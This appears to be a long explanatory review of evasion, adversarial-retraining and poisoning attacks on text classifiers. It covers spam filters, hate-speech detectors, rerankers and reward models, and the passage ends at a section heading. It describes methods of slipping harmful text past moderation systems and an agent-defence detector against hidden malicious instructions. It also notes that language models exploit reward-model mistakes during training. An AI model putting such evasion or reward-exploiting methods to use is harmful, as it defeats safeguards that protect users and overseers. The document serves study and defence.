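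Simple additions have done much less damage to offensive language classifiers. In *On the Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers*, Rusert, Shafiq and Srinivasan (2022) added the single word "love" to offensive tweets, an attack that Gröndahl and colleagues had introduced in 2018. Two of the classifiers they tested build on BERT, a neural language model that Google had trained on a large body of text.

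| Classifier | Method | Offensive tweets detected | After adding "love" |
|---|---|---|---|
| NULI | BERT | 61% | 61% |
| vradivchev | BERT | 69% | 55% |
| MIDAS | three older neural networks that vote | 66% | 58% |
| Perspective | Google's toxicity service | 68% | 67% |
| Lexicon | list of offensive words | 54% | 54% |

The two BERT classifiers differ by 14 points, so the choice of network alone doesn't determine how vulnerable a system is. Unlike the other, vradivchev deletes common words such as "the" and "of" before classification. Rusert and colleagues suspect that losing this context made it more vulnerable to another of their attacks, and the same may be true here.

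Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, found even less effect on spam. They trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on text messages and altered a few spam messages with misspellings, extra spaces and a polite closing line such as "Thanks for your time." None passed as legitimate. In the same study, an attack on a network that reads handwritten digits cut its accuracy from 98.63% to 1.72%. Hummel and colleagues conclude that vulnerability depends strongly on whether the input is text or an image. Their comparison can't establish this, because they optimised the image attack against the network but chose the text changes in advance.

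### Many small weights

Goodfellow and colleagues explain adversarial examples by the number of inputs a classifier has. Suppose a linear classifier has n inputs whose weights have an average size of m. An attacker who changes each input by ε, always in the harmful direction, changes the score by:

change in score = ε × m × n

With ε = 0.01 and m = 0.1, the score of a classifier with 1,000 inputs changes by 1. With 100,000 inputs, it changes by 100, even though no input changes by more than 0.01. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks behave much like linear classifiers, because designers make training easier by choosing components that are close to linear. In their test on handwritten digits, the attack produced an error rate of 99.9% in a linear classifier and 89.4% in a neural network.

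The sum works differently for added words. Someone who adds k words makes k large changes, so the score moves by k times the average weight of those words, however many other words the classifier knows. A larger vocabulary helps the attacker only by offering more strong words to choose from. The explanation fits the long lists in Lowd and Meek's experiments, where more than a hundred weak words together outweighed a sales pitch, but not the case of "championship", where one word was enough.

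Evidence on whether networks are linear enough for this explanation is mixed. The search for universal triggers estimates each word's effect as if the network were linear around the current text. Since the search succeeds, the estimate must be useful. But the strict version of the explanation assumes that an input and its altered version fall within one region where the network is exactly linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found this false for the image networks it tested, which departed from linearity more often in the direction of the attack than in random directions. A looser version could still hold for text, because an attacker who recalculates after every replacement needs only a rough estimate at each step.

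### Features that predict well but change easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace the problem to the training data. They give the two classes the values y = +1 and y = −1, and treat a feature as a function f that assigns a number to each input. A feature is useful if it agrees with the correct label on average:

average of y × f(x) > 0

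A useful feature is robust if this average stays above zero after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each input, and non-robust otherwise.

The definitions carry over to added words if the allowed changes are the texts in R_k(x) that keep their correct label. In an invented example, half of all posts are hateful (+1) and half are friendly (−1). One feature is +1 if a post has no friendly words and −1 if it has any. It is right for 80% of the posts in each class, so the average of the feature times the label is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If every hateful poster then adds a friendly word, the feature is wrong for all hateful posts and still right for 80% of friendly ones. The average falls to (−1 + 0.6) / 2 = −0.2, which means the feature is now wrong more often than right.

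A second feature is +1 if a post contains an insult and −1 if it doesn't, and it is also right 80% of the time. Adding words to a hateful post cannot remove an insult, so the average stays at 0.6. The two features are equally useful on ordinary posts, and ordinary training will use both.

Ilyas and colleagues tested their theory on images. They altered each training image almost invisibly until a network assigned it to a different class, then labelled it as that class. To a person, the images looked mislabelled. But a new network trained on them did well on ordinary images with correct labels, so the alterations must have carried real information about the classes. The researchers also rebuilt the training images to keep only what a robust network used. Ordinary training on those images produced a much more robust network.

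Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover every case, since some adversarial examples do not use non-robust features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", blind spots in one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are as useful as Ilyas and colleagues claim, since useful features should also be enough to learn good general representations of images. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features are fragments of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers. That last idea suits text well. Human readers also take "love" as a sign of friendliness, so it is not a hidden pattern, but it is weak evidence because anyone can easily add it.

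The clearest support from text comes from SNLI. Wallace and colleagues ranked words by how strongly each was associated with one label in the dataset, and "nobody" ranked highest for contradiction. They then tried strongly associated words without running the search. "No", "tv" and "naked" each cut one model's accuracy on entailment pairs to below 4%, so counting words in the training data was enough to predict what would fool the model. The same method did poorly in reading comprehension, where words chosen by association worked only slightly better than adding the attacker's chosen answer alone.

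*Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck* (2022) tried to remove non-robust features from BERT with an extra layer that limits how much information passes through. Accuracy on attacked texts rose from 2.7% to 37.1%. The result is consistent with the theory, but the study assumes that the layer filters out non-robust features, and the gain could have come from the layer's other effects. The attack replaced words rather than adding them, so the result may not hold for added words.

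### Mixed posts are rare in the training data

Adding hate to a friendly post makes it hateful, but a hateful post may well remain hateful after someone adds friendly words. A classifier has to learn this asymmetry from examples that contain both kinds of language.

Suppose every post in the training data is either purely hateful or purely friendly. A classifier could learn to flag a post if its hateful words outweigh its friendly ones, or to flag it if it contains any hateful words.

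| Post | Flag if hateful words outweigh friendly ones | Flag if there are any hateful words | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful words only | flagged | flagged | hateful |
| Friendly words only | not flagged | not flagged | friendly |
| Equal amounts of both | not flagged | flagged | hateful |

Both rules classify the training data perfectly and disagree only on the mixed post. A learning algorithm that uses every helpful feature will tend to learn the first rule, because friendly words help it classify the training posts. The lexicon in Rusert and colleagues' test follows the second rule, so "love" had no effect on it, but it also detected the fewest offensive tweets before the attack. The second rule also makes mistakes, because someone may quote an insult to condemn it, or swear without hating anyone. Gröndahl and colleagues found that one curse word raised Perspective's toxicity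 score for "I love you" from 0.02 to 0.77.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, show how such gaps in the data arise. They argue that in tasks that require understanding language, no single word should reveal the label, because its meaning depends on its context. They then model a biased collector who discards some examples. Suppose "love" is equally common in hateful and friendly posts, but the collector discards a hateful post containing "love" with probability r and draws another post instead. Among the collected posts that contain "love", the share that are friendly is:

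1 / (2 − r)

The share is one half when r = 0, as it should be, and two thirds when r = 0.5. Collecting more posts in the same way doesn't correct this, and only makes the false pattern more statistically certain.

Gardner and colleagues also checked whether neural networks pick up these patterns. They gave single words to two BERT-like networks and compared words that had a strong statistical link to a label with words that had a weak one. The strongly linked words raised the predicted probability of their label by 2.2 to 14.7 percentage points more than the weakly linked ones. Some were ordinary words such as "for", "to" and "near". Most would be too weak to serve as one-word triggers, but an attacker would have many of them to combine.

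*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) argues that a dataset can still contain misleading patterns even if each word occurs equally often with every label, because models can also exploit combinations of words. None of these studies tests the missing-posts explanation directly on hate speech. That would require training the same classifier with and without mixed posts, then attacking both versions.

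### Dilution in a longer text

Added words could also work by making the harmful part a smaller share of the text. Some networks average the embeddings of all the words before choosing a label. Suppose a five-word insult has an average harm score of 0.8, and the filter blocks posts that average above 0.5. Adding five neutral words that each score 0 lowers the average to 0.4, so the post passes. The same neutral words would not change the total in a filter that adds up word weights. Many newer networks can learn to give some words more influence than others, so dilution may affect them less.

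In the film reviews, the choice of added words mattered too much for dilution to be the main cause. Putting one well-chosen word in front of the reviews nearly halved accuracy, even though one word added to a 20-word review makes up less than 5% of the text. Longer triggers worked better, but the search had picked every word in them for its effect, so they could equally have worked because the words' weights added up.

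### Tests of moderation services

The most direct evidence on dilution comes from *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (Yang, Malloy and colleagues, 2026), which tested thirteen widely used moderation systems, including commercial services from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI. The study used harmful texts altered with benign material and other changes that keep the harmful message recognisable to people.

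For ten of the systems, the study gives results in five categories of harm, such as hate and violence. Depending on the category, these systems detected between 45% and 100% of the original texts. When the attacker had one attempt, the systems detected between 0% and 17% of the altered texts, and with up to three attempts, they detected less than 1%. In the version used for the single attempt, 92% of human participants still recognised the harmful content. The researchers had told them to expect harmful language, so other readers might notice it less often.

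Yang and colleagues also varied the share of benign words and plotted how a language model represented the resulting texts. With 10% of the benign words kept, the altered texts overlapped with the harmful ones. With 70% they lay in between, and with 90% they were among the benign ones. This shift is what we would expect from dilution, but the benign words came from customer reviews that gave the highest rating, so keeping more of them also added more praise. The plot can't separate the effect of length from that of friendly words.

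The shift also doesn't explain why the attack succeeded. Across ratios of benign text from 0.01 to 0.9, the evasion rate stayed between 94.6% and 100% on Google's Perspective and between 91.9% and 100% on Microsoft's service. If dilution were the main cause, the attack should have failed more often when there was little benign text. Mixing harmful and benign text without the other changes gave an evasion rate of about 70% on Perspective, compared with 99% for the full attack. So benign text made a large difference there, far more than the one-point drop that Rusert and colleagues got from "love". The two results aren't strictly comparable, because mixing breaks up the harmful message, whereas a good word attack leaves it whole.

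The study has no test that adds friendly text before or after an otherwise unchanged message, so its headline rates don't measure how often good word attacks succeed. It covers automated detectors alone, but platforms can also send doubtful posts to human moderators or restrict accounts that submit many variants. Some of the language models it tested, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, are no longer their makers' newest. The evasion rates are for detectors as their providers supplied them, before any retraining on the altered texts.

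## Does retraining on obfuscated text make a classifier robust?

Retraining on obfuscated texts usually restores a classifier's performance against the same obfuscation. It gives much less protection, and in some experiments none, when the attacker changes the obfuscation. This is because retraining guards against a collection of past attacks rather than every possible attack.

### The worst case and a sample of it

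Training adjusts a classifier's weights, written together as θ, to reduce a quantity called the loss. The loss for a text is high when the classifier gives a low probability to the text's correct label, y. In its strict form, adversarial training minimises the loss on the most damaging text that an attacker could produce:

minimise over θ: the sum, over all training texts x, of [the maximum of loss(θ, x′, y) over every x′ in R_k(x)]

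As before, R_k(x) is the set of texts an attacker can make from x by adding at most k words, but here it excludes texts whose correct label is no longer y. Only senders of harmful texts have a reason to attack, so if x is harmless, R_k(x) contains only x.

The most damaging addition depends on θ, so it can change whenever the weights change. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, describe the usual procedure as a loop. The developer updates the weights while holding the attacks fixed, then recomputes the attacks against the new weights, and repeats. Their version also includes the original texts:

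α × (loss on attacked texts) + (1 − α) × (loss on original texts)

With α = 0 this is ordinary training, and a larger α puts more emphasis on attacked texts.

A mail service that saves disguised messages, labels them as spam and retrains once leaves out the recomputation. It solves an easier problem:

minimise over θ: the sum, over all training texts x, of loss(θ, a(x), y)

Here a(x) is the stored disguise, which the spammer found against the old weights. It is one member of R_k(x), so its loss can't exceed the maximum over that set and may be far lower. After retraining, the toy spam filter gives the stored disguise a score of 5.0, above the threshold of 3. But suppose the retrained filter gives "invoice" a weight of −1.5 and "holiday" a weight of −1.0. Adding those two words lowers the score to 2.5, and the prize message gets through again.

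To guard this filter against every four-word addition, training would have to keep the prize message's score above 3 even after adding the four most negative weights in the vocabulary. This restricts the weights of all good words, including those no spammer has used yet.

Lowd and Meek trained a maximum entropy filter with smaller weights. Attackers needed 60% to 100% more words to get past it, but it was still easier to evade than naive Bayes. Even smaller weights might have made it harder to evade but less accurate on ordinary mail. With neural networks, nobody can check every possible addition, so even the full training loop uses approximate attacks.

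### How retraining changes a word's weight

Naive Bayes shows most clearly why retraining works against a fixed attack. Suppose a word occurs in 20 of 10,000 spam messages and 200 of 10,000 legitimate ones. Its weight is:

ln [(20 / 10,000) / (200 / 10,000)] = ln(0.1) = −2.30

Spammers discover the word and add it to their messages, until 1,000 of the 10,000 spam messages in the training data contain it. After retraining, its weight is:

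ln [(1,000 / 10,000) / (200 / 10,000)] = ln(5) = +1.61

After retraining, adding ten of the words that spammers used to evade the filter raises a message's spam score by 16.1, whereas before it lowered the score by 23.0. A spammer who keeps using the old list therefore does worse than one who adds nothing. A word's weight reaches zero when 200 spam messages contain it, so retraining can remove the word's benefit even if spammers use it in only 2% of their messages.

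The word still occurs in 2% of legitimate messages. Each of these now scores 3.91 higher than before, so those that were close to the threshold become false positives.

Retraining leaves a good word's weight at −2.30 if spammers haven't used that word. In logistic regression, the weights of unused words may change too, but not necessarily in a helpful direction. The training data must also contain the disguise, which is why Wittel and Wu's undisguised advertisement did so little to help SpamBayes.

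Spammers can slow this process by varying their words. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 spam messages are disguised, but each contains ten words drawn at random from a list of 1,000. Each word on the list then occurs in about 30 spam messages instead of 20, and its weight changes only from −2.30 to −1.90. Ten words from the list still lower the score by 19.0. To neutralise a long list, the filter needs many more examples than it would for a short one, or it must give more influence to the examples it has.

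### Spam filters and the words that beat them

For their retraining experiment, Lowd and Meek split their 10,000 test messages in half, one half for retraining the filters and the other for testing them again. In the retraining half, they disguised each spam message by adding random words from a list of 1,000, one at a time, until the message got past the filter. If 100 words weren't enough, they left the message as it was.

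This half had only 5,000 messages, while the original training data had 500,000, so Lowd and Meek made between one and 100 copies of them before retraining to increase their influence. The table shows how much more or less spam the filters blocked than the original filters did when no one attacked them. The "first" lists contain the first good words the attacker found by sending test messages, and the "best" lists contain the strongest.

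| Filter and word list | Attack, before retraining | Attack, after retraining | No attack, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, first | −62.52% | +0.02% | +0.02% |
| Naive Bayes, best | −87.22% | +1.38% | +1.38% |
| Maximum entropy, first | −99.76% | +0.30% | +0.60% |
| Maximum entropy, best | −99.94% | −0.15% | +0.90% |

Before retraining, the attack got almost all spam past the maximum entropy filter. After retraining, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attack. This is strong evidence that retraining protects a filter against a word list that appears in its new training data, even a list of 1,000 words.

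Lowd and Meek don't describe searching for new good words against the retrained filters, so the experiment doesn't measure how the filters would do against an adaptive attacker. They write that they "assume (and hope!)" that a filter can retrain faster than spammers can find new lists. Their search results give some reason to doubt this. More than 60% of the time, the simpler search found 100 good words with fewer than 1,000 test messages. In other runs they collected as many as 5,000 good words, so a list of 1,000 didn't include them all. We don't know how strong the remaining words would have been after retraining.

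Some details of the design also favoured retraining. Lowd and Meek chose the number of copies that gave the best results on the test data, which tends to overstate performance on new mail. The retraining messages came from the same week as the test messages, whereas the original training data was older. Some of the improvement could have come from the fresh mail, and Lowd and Meek did not test a filter retrained on that mail without the attacks. These details could explain gains of about 1%, but not the recovery from a loss of more than 99%.

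### Hate speech classifiers

Gröndahl and colleagues ran a similar experiment on seven hate speech classifiers. In one attack, they added 10 to 50 words to the end of each hateful test post, choosing them at random from words common in the non-hateful training posts. In another, they removed all the spaces from each hateful post. For each attack, they then retrained the classifiers with altered copies of the training texts.

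The classifiers that use words as features include a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes a text in order, and a network that combines a convolutional neural network with a gated recurrent unit (CNN+GRU). The table gives F1 scores for the hateful class.

| Classifier and training data | Unaltered | Words added | Words added, retrained | Spaces removed | Spaces removed, retrained |
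|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on characters, Wikipedia comments | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Simple neural network on characters, Wikipedia comments | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| LSTM on words, racist and sexist tweets | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| CNN+GRU on words, racist and sexist tweets | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| CNN+GRU on words, tweets about refugees and Muslims | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
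| CNN+GRU on words, hateful against all other tweets | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Logistic regression on words, three classes of tweet | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Added words cut the LSTM's score from 0.70 to 0.15, and retraining brought it back to 0.69. The score also drops when the classifier flags ordinary posts by mistake, so the LSTM can't have recovered just by flagging everything. As in the spam experiment, though, the retrained classifier was tested on the same kind of attack it had been trained on. The test posts had new random words, but the words came from the same list, in similar numbers, and were always added at the end.

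Retraining barely helped the word classifiers when the attack removed spaces. "I hate you" becomes "Ihateyou", which a word classifier treats as one unknown word. Adding "Ihateyou" to the training data teaches it one new word, which helps only if someone posts that exact string. The character classifiers recovered completely because "Ihateyou" still contains familiar fragments such as "hate". Retraining can therefore fail even against a fixed attack if the altered training and test texts share no features. When the attack replaced letters with digits, always in the same way, retraining raised the LSTM's score from 0.19 to 0.71.

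Retraining made the last classifier in the table worse. It sorts tweets into three classes (hateful, offensive but not hateful, and neither), and 77% of its data is in the offensive class. Friendly or neutral words don't make a hateful tweet look offensive, so the attack lowered the score only from 0.50 to 0.45. Retraining then lowered it to 0.30. Gröndahl and colleagues attribute both results to class imbalance.

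The same imbalance may explain why the network that separates hateful tweets from all others recovered only weakly. Only about one tweet in 17 in its data is hateful, and the researchers expect retraining on such data to make the network associate the added words mainly with the non-hateful class. Real platforms would probably have this problem too, since most posts aren't hateful. Giving the rare attacked examples more influence, as Lowd and Meek did by adding copies, might help, but Gröndahl and colleagues don't report trying it.

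### Perspective and the "love" test

Google's toxicity service, Perspective, provides limited evidence of the same pattern in a deployed classifier. In 2017, researchers at the University of Washington took nine rude comments about politics and climate change and altered them by hand with typos, punctuation and spaces. The altered comments received scores between 0.02 and 0.20, on a scale from 0 to 1. When Gröndahl and colleagues submitted the same altered comments the following year, the scores were between 0.38 and 0.94, so Google had evidently updated the service.

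They then tried a different attack, which removed the spaces from each of the nine comments and added the word "love". Scores fell from between 0.88 and 0.99 to between 0.15 and 0.37, all below the 0.40 limit under which Perspective described a comment as unlikely to seem toxic. The update had made the service more resistant to the known attack, but not to this new one. Nine comments are too few to give a success rate, and it isn't known whether Google retrained the model on altered text or changed something else.

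Aalto University says in its news release, *Hate speech-detecting AIs are fools for ‘love’*, that either removing spaces or adding innocuous words could still fool Perspective. The published scores are only for the two changes together. In Rusert and colleagues' later test, adding "love" alone reduced Perspective's detection rate by just one percentage point, so removing the spaces probably caused most of the combined effect.

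Researchers will soon be unable to settle such questions by experimenting on Perspective. Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs it, will close the service after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. It stopped considering requests for access after February 2026. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) found 241 research papers that used or discussed the service, including 83 that mainly evaluated it as a toxicity detector. Once it closes, nobody will be able to repeat those evaluations or try new attacks on it.

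### Moving and rewording the added sentence

A small change to the added text can undo the benefit of retraining. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, showed this with models that answer questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. The best system at the time had an F1 score of 84.7%, and people scored 91.2%. Jia and Liang gave each paragraph an extra, distracting sentence that resembled the question but didn't answer it.

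Their method alters the question, makes up a false answer of the right type and combines the two into a statement. In an invented example, the question is "Which city did the composer move to in 1880?" and the answer in the paragraph is Prague. The distracting sentence could be "The painter moved to Chicago in 1881." It doesn't contradict the paragraph, and a careful reader would ignore it. A model that picks a sentence because it shares words with the question may answer "Chicago".

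Jia and Liang then retrained a model on paragraphs with such sentences, and it became much better at ignoring them. But most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers put the distracting sentence at the beginning of the paragraph instead of the end and used different false answers.

*Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) explains that a model retrained on passages with an added distracting sentence can learn two simple rules. The distracting sentence always came last, so a model could do well by learning that the last sentence rarely contains the answer. The false answers came from a fixed set, so it could also learn never to choose them. Neither rule requires the model to understand which sentence answers the question, and no retraining example penalises either one.

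Gröndahl and colleagues also always placed their added words at the end, so their retrained classifiers may have learned a similar shortcut, such as giving less weight to the end of a post. Putting the friendly words first would test this, but they didn't report doing so.

The 2018 paper proposes retraining on more varied distracting sentences. Variety alone didn't enable the model to handle sentences that swap a word for its opposite. The model also needed extra features that mark relationships between words, such as opposites, and those features helped only when combined with the varied examples. More varied training data makes shortcuts less useful, but the model still needs a way to represent the distinction it must learn.

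### Does training against one attack protect against another?

The most systematic evidence on robustness transfer comes from *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026), which studies models that score text. These include rerankers, which order search results by how well each passage answers a query. Rerankers don't classify text as harmless or harmful, but adding text to raise a passage's score is much the same problem as adding text to lower a spam score.

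To attack their rerankers by sentence insertion, the researchers added an unrelated sentence to a relevant passage and counted the attack as successful if the score went up at all. In the editing attacks, they started with an irrelevant passage and changed it step by step until it ranked first among 100 passages. The edits were simple changes to characters and words, swaps guided by the reranker's internal calculations, or swaps generated by a separate language model to sound natural in context.

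They then trained rerankers against different attacks. The table gives success rates, with the average number of edits in brackets. A failed editing attack counts as 512 edits, the maximum allowed. The percentages for insertion aren't comparable with those for editing because the definitions of success differ.

| Training | Inserted sentences | Simple edits | Guided swaps | Natural swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
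| Ordinary | 21.1% | 94.2% (122) | 97.9% (62) | 93.8% (88) |
| Inserted text | 0.20% | 96.2% (112) | 100% (52) | 95.9% (83) |
| Simple edits | 23.0% | 75.6% (270) | 95.2% (106) | 90.7% (115) |
| Guided swaps | 21.8% | 85.2% (202) | 88.3% (178) | 91.4% (111) |
| Shifted embeddings | 20.1% | 91.1% (168) | 97.6% (76) | 94.9% (91) |
| Combined | 0.32% | 80.8% (273) | 94.5% (151) | 92.4% (116) |

Training the reranker on inserted text stopped almost all insertion attacks but made it slightly easier to fool with edits. Training on edits gave some protection against other kinds of edits but none against inserted sentences. A defender who tests only the attack used in training would conclude that either method works well, but an attacker could switch to the other kind.

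Tamber and colleagues measured the 0.20% figure on sentences that didn't appear in the training data, so the reranker hadn't merely memorised them. But they chose the sentences at random, and a real attacker would look for ones that work. If each sentence had an independent 0.2% chance of success, an attacker who tried 100 of them on one passage would succeed about 18% of the time. The true rate could be lower if the successes are concentrated in a few vulnerable passages, or higher if the attacker searches better than chance.

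Transfer was better in reward models, which score a language model's answers so that developers can use the scores to train it. Training reward models on inserted text also made the editing attacks harder. The average number of simple edits needed rose from 98 to 163, and the number of guided swaps from 94 to 142. It is unclear why reward models differ from rerankers, so a result for one kind of model may not hold for another, including a spam filter.

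### Combining several kinds of training

One response is to train against all the known attacks at once. For each passage, Tamber and colleagues' combined method randomly applies a simple edit, a guided swap or an insertion, and penalises the model if the altered passage scores higher than the original. It also shifts every word's embedding slightly in the most harmful direction. The combined reranker resisted both insertion and editing better than the ordinary one, and its average score for ranking quality on its normal task rose from 61.5 to 62.4.

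Natural swaps are the best test of whether this protection extends to new attacks, because the combined training didn't include them. Their success rate hardly changed, falling from 93.8% to 92.4%, although attackers needed about a third more edits. And this was a fairly easy test, since the training included another kind of swap. The combined method was also less effective against guided swaps than training on guided swaps alone. It trains the model on more kinds of attack, but an attacker who finds a kind it left out still has an advantage.

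Reward models also allow a more realistic test of robustness. A language model in training effectively becomes an adaptive attacker, because training favours any answer that the reward model scores highly, including answers that exploit its mistakes. Tamber and colleagues trained language models using ordinary and robust reward models, then had another AI system compare their answers. At one setting, the judge preferred the model trained with the medium-strength robust reward model in 46.3% of comparisons and the model trained with the ordinary one in 42.6%, with the rest tied. The difference was statistically significant but small.

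### A detector trained on shifted feature vectors

Liu and colleagues found better transfer on a different task. Their detector, released in August 2026, protects AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email and banking services. An attacker can hide an instruction, such as to send money, in a web page or message and hope the agent follows it. The detector checks each sentence of the text and removes any that looks like a malicious instruction.

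It represents each sentence as a feature vector, a list of numbers with two parts. The first part is the embedding of the sentence alone. The second is the difference the sentence makes to the embedding of the user's request and the whole document. The second part helps because the same instruction may be harmless in one document and suspicious in another.

Liu and colleagues compared two kinds of adversarial training. One asks a language model to reword the malicious sentences. The other leaves the text alone and changes the feature vector x by a small vector δ that makes the classifier's error as large as possible:

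maximise loss(x + δ, malicious), with no component of δ larger than ε in size

The detector trains on x + δ with the label "malicious". This gave almost the same results as training on reworded sentences, though the reworded sentences preserved slightly more of the agent's usefulness. There was reason to doubt that training on x + δ would help against real texts because, like the shifted word embeddings discussed earlier, it may not correspond to any real sentence.

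The test was demanding in one respect, because an automated attacker repeatedly rewrote the malicious instruction and checked whether the defended agent obeyed it. On AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks for agents, this adaptive attack succeeded 52.5% of the time without a defence and 8.0% of the time with the detector before adversarial training. Adversarial training could reduce this to 0%, though the agent then completed modestly fewer tasks. The tradeoff depended heavily on the kind of task. On banking tasks, attack success fell sharply with almost no loss of usefulness, but on GitHub tasks, the agent lost much of its usefulness for a small gain in security.

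This is good evidence that training on simple rewordings can protect against stronger, adaptive rewordings. It is weaker evidence about added words, because the study doesn't separately test an attacker who keeps the malicious sentence and pads it with harmless material. The detector also judges each sentence individually, so harmless text elsewhere in the document can't dilute a malicious sentence as easily as it might in a classifier that labels the whole document at once.

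The reranker results suggest that the finding may not extend to inserted text. Tamber and colleagues also shifted embeddings during training, though for individual words rather than whole sentences, and inserted sentences succeeded 20.1% of the time with this training and 21.1% without it. A small shift may approximate rewording a sentence, which keeps its meaning roughly the same, but be a poor approximation of inserting new material.

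### What a fair test of retraining includes

Most importantly, a robustness test must include a new search against the retrained classifier. For a good word attack, this means looking for new words with the same access to the classifier as before. In Liu and colleagues' tests of other detectors, PIGuard reduced the success of a standard fixed attack on AgentDojo to 0.0%, but the adaptive attack succeeded 26.7% of the time.

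The search also has to be thorough, because an attacker who fails in 100 attempts might succeed in 10,000. Researchers should therefore report how many attempts the search made. Tamber and colleagues allowed up to 512 rounds of editing with 256 candidates in each, and found that smaller limits made their models look more robust than they were.

Testing should cover kinds of attack that were absent from the retraining data. *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations* (Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2023) does this for images. The researchers created 22 ways to disguise an image, such as overlaying patterns or other pictures, and reserved three of them for testing. A classifier gets credit for an image only if it recognises all three disguised versions, because an attacker can try several disguises and needs only one to work.

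Networks trained on the other 19 disguises recognised those very well but improved much less on the three new ones. Adding more disguises to the training data didn't steadily improve accuracy, which rose mainly when an added disguise resembled one in the test. Some larger networks that had never trained on disguised images did better than a smaller one trained on all 19, so a test of retraining should also compare it with using a better classifier.

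The equivalent test for added text would be to retrain a classifier on posts with friendly words at the end, then test it on posts with friendly words at the beginning, whole sentences, words from another list and passages on unrelated topics. A post should count as detected only if the classifier catches every version of it. People also need to check that the altered posts are still hateful. For their images, Stimberg and colleagues inspected 50 examples of each disguise and accepted its settings only if at most two were unrecognisable.

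Retraining is of little use if the classifier catches attacked texts but now blocks innocent ones. These errors will be concentrated in messages that contain the words from the attack, so an average over all ordinary mail could hide them. After retraining on disguises that mention meetings and agendas, researchers should measure false positives on real emails about those topics. They should also compare the classifier with one retrained on the same amount of new, unattacked text, and use data kept out of the final test to choose settings such as the number of copies.

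Researchers should repeat these measurements after routine updates, since new training data may reduce robustness over time. For authorship classifiers, they should also run the retrained classifier on the original disguised texts, because writers can't change the disguise of a text they have already published.

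## How can misleading text corrupt the data a classifier is retrained on?

Retraining a spam filter on incoming mail lets senders supply part of its training data. An attacker can exploit this even if every label is correct, by sending spam full of ordinary words. When that spam enters the training data labeled as spam, the filter learns to treat those words as suspicious and starts to block legitimate mail that contains them.

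Retraining against a good word attack creates such false positives as a side effect. A poisoner's goal is to cause them, so the attack uses the words that will produce the most.

### Getting into the training data

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tested such attacks on SpamBayes, which had more than 700,000 downloads at the time. In their scenario, an organisation retrains the filter about once a week on everyone's mail. The attacker can write anything in the body of an email but has little control over its headers, and the organisation always correctly labels the attack emails as spam.

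The attack depends on the attacker being able to get emails into the training data, which the researchers call the contamination assumption. This is true by default if the organisation retrains on all its mail. It is also true if people label the training messages by hand, since a careful person would mark the attack emails as spam. An organisation that trains only on the filter's mistakes is harder to reach, because the attacker must first get an email past the current filter, though a message full of good words might do that.

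### How SpamBayes scores a message

SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 (typical of legitimate mail) and 1 (typical of spam). The raw score compares how common the word is in the two classes:

raw score = share of spam with the word / (share of spam with the word + share of legitimate mail with the word)

A word that has appeared in only a few messages could get an extreme raw score by chance, so the filter pulls it towards a default value x:

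score = (s × x + n × raw score) / (s + n)

Here n is the number of training messages that contain the word, and s determines how much the default counts. To label a message, SpamBayes takes up to 150 of its words, choosing those with scores furthest from 0.5 and ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines their scores using a method that the statistician Ronald Fisher devised for pooling independent tests:

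message score = (1 + H − S) / 2

H is close to 1 when the words' scores are high, and S is close to 1 when they are low. By default, the filter labels a message as spam if the result is above 0.9, as legitimate if it is 0.15 or less, and as "unsure" in between.

Poisoning changes the scores of rare words most. Suppose the training data has 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages. "Meeting" occurs in 1% of the spam and 10% of the legitimate mail, so its raw score is 0.09. "Thermostat" occurs in ten legitimate messages and no spam, so its raw score is 0. If the organisation then trains on 101 attack emails that contain both words, the raw score of "thermostat" rises to 0.91, while that of "meeting" rises only to 0.23, which is still evidence that a message is legitimate.

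### The dictionary attack

Adding a word to an attack email raises that word's score without changing the scores of the email's other words, and raising a word's score never lowers a message's score. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail should therefore include as many words as possible. Nelson and colleagues call this a dictionary attack. They tried it with an English dictionary of 98,568 words and with the 90,000 most common words in a collection of Usenet posts, a list that included slang and misspellings.

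Researchers trained SpamBayes on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a public collection based on Enron's email. With 101 attack emails added, about 1% of the training data, the Usenet version of the attack made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate messages. The dictionary version did less damage, while a simulated attack with every possible word soon made the filter label all legitimate mail as spam. The attacks had little effect on how the filter labelled actual spam. The spammer gains because users who keep losing real mail will turn the filter off and then see all the spam.

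The 1% figure counts messages, so it doesn't reflect how long the attack emails were. When attack emails made up 2% of the messages, those in the Usenet version contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail combined. A limit on message length would probably have kept such emails out of the training data, though an attacker could respond by spreading the words over more messages. Nelson and colleagues didn't test the limit or that response.

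### The focused attack

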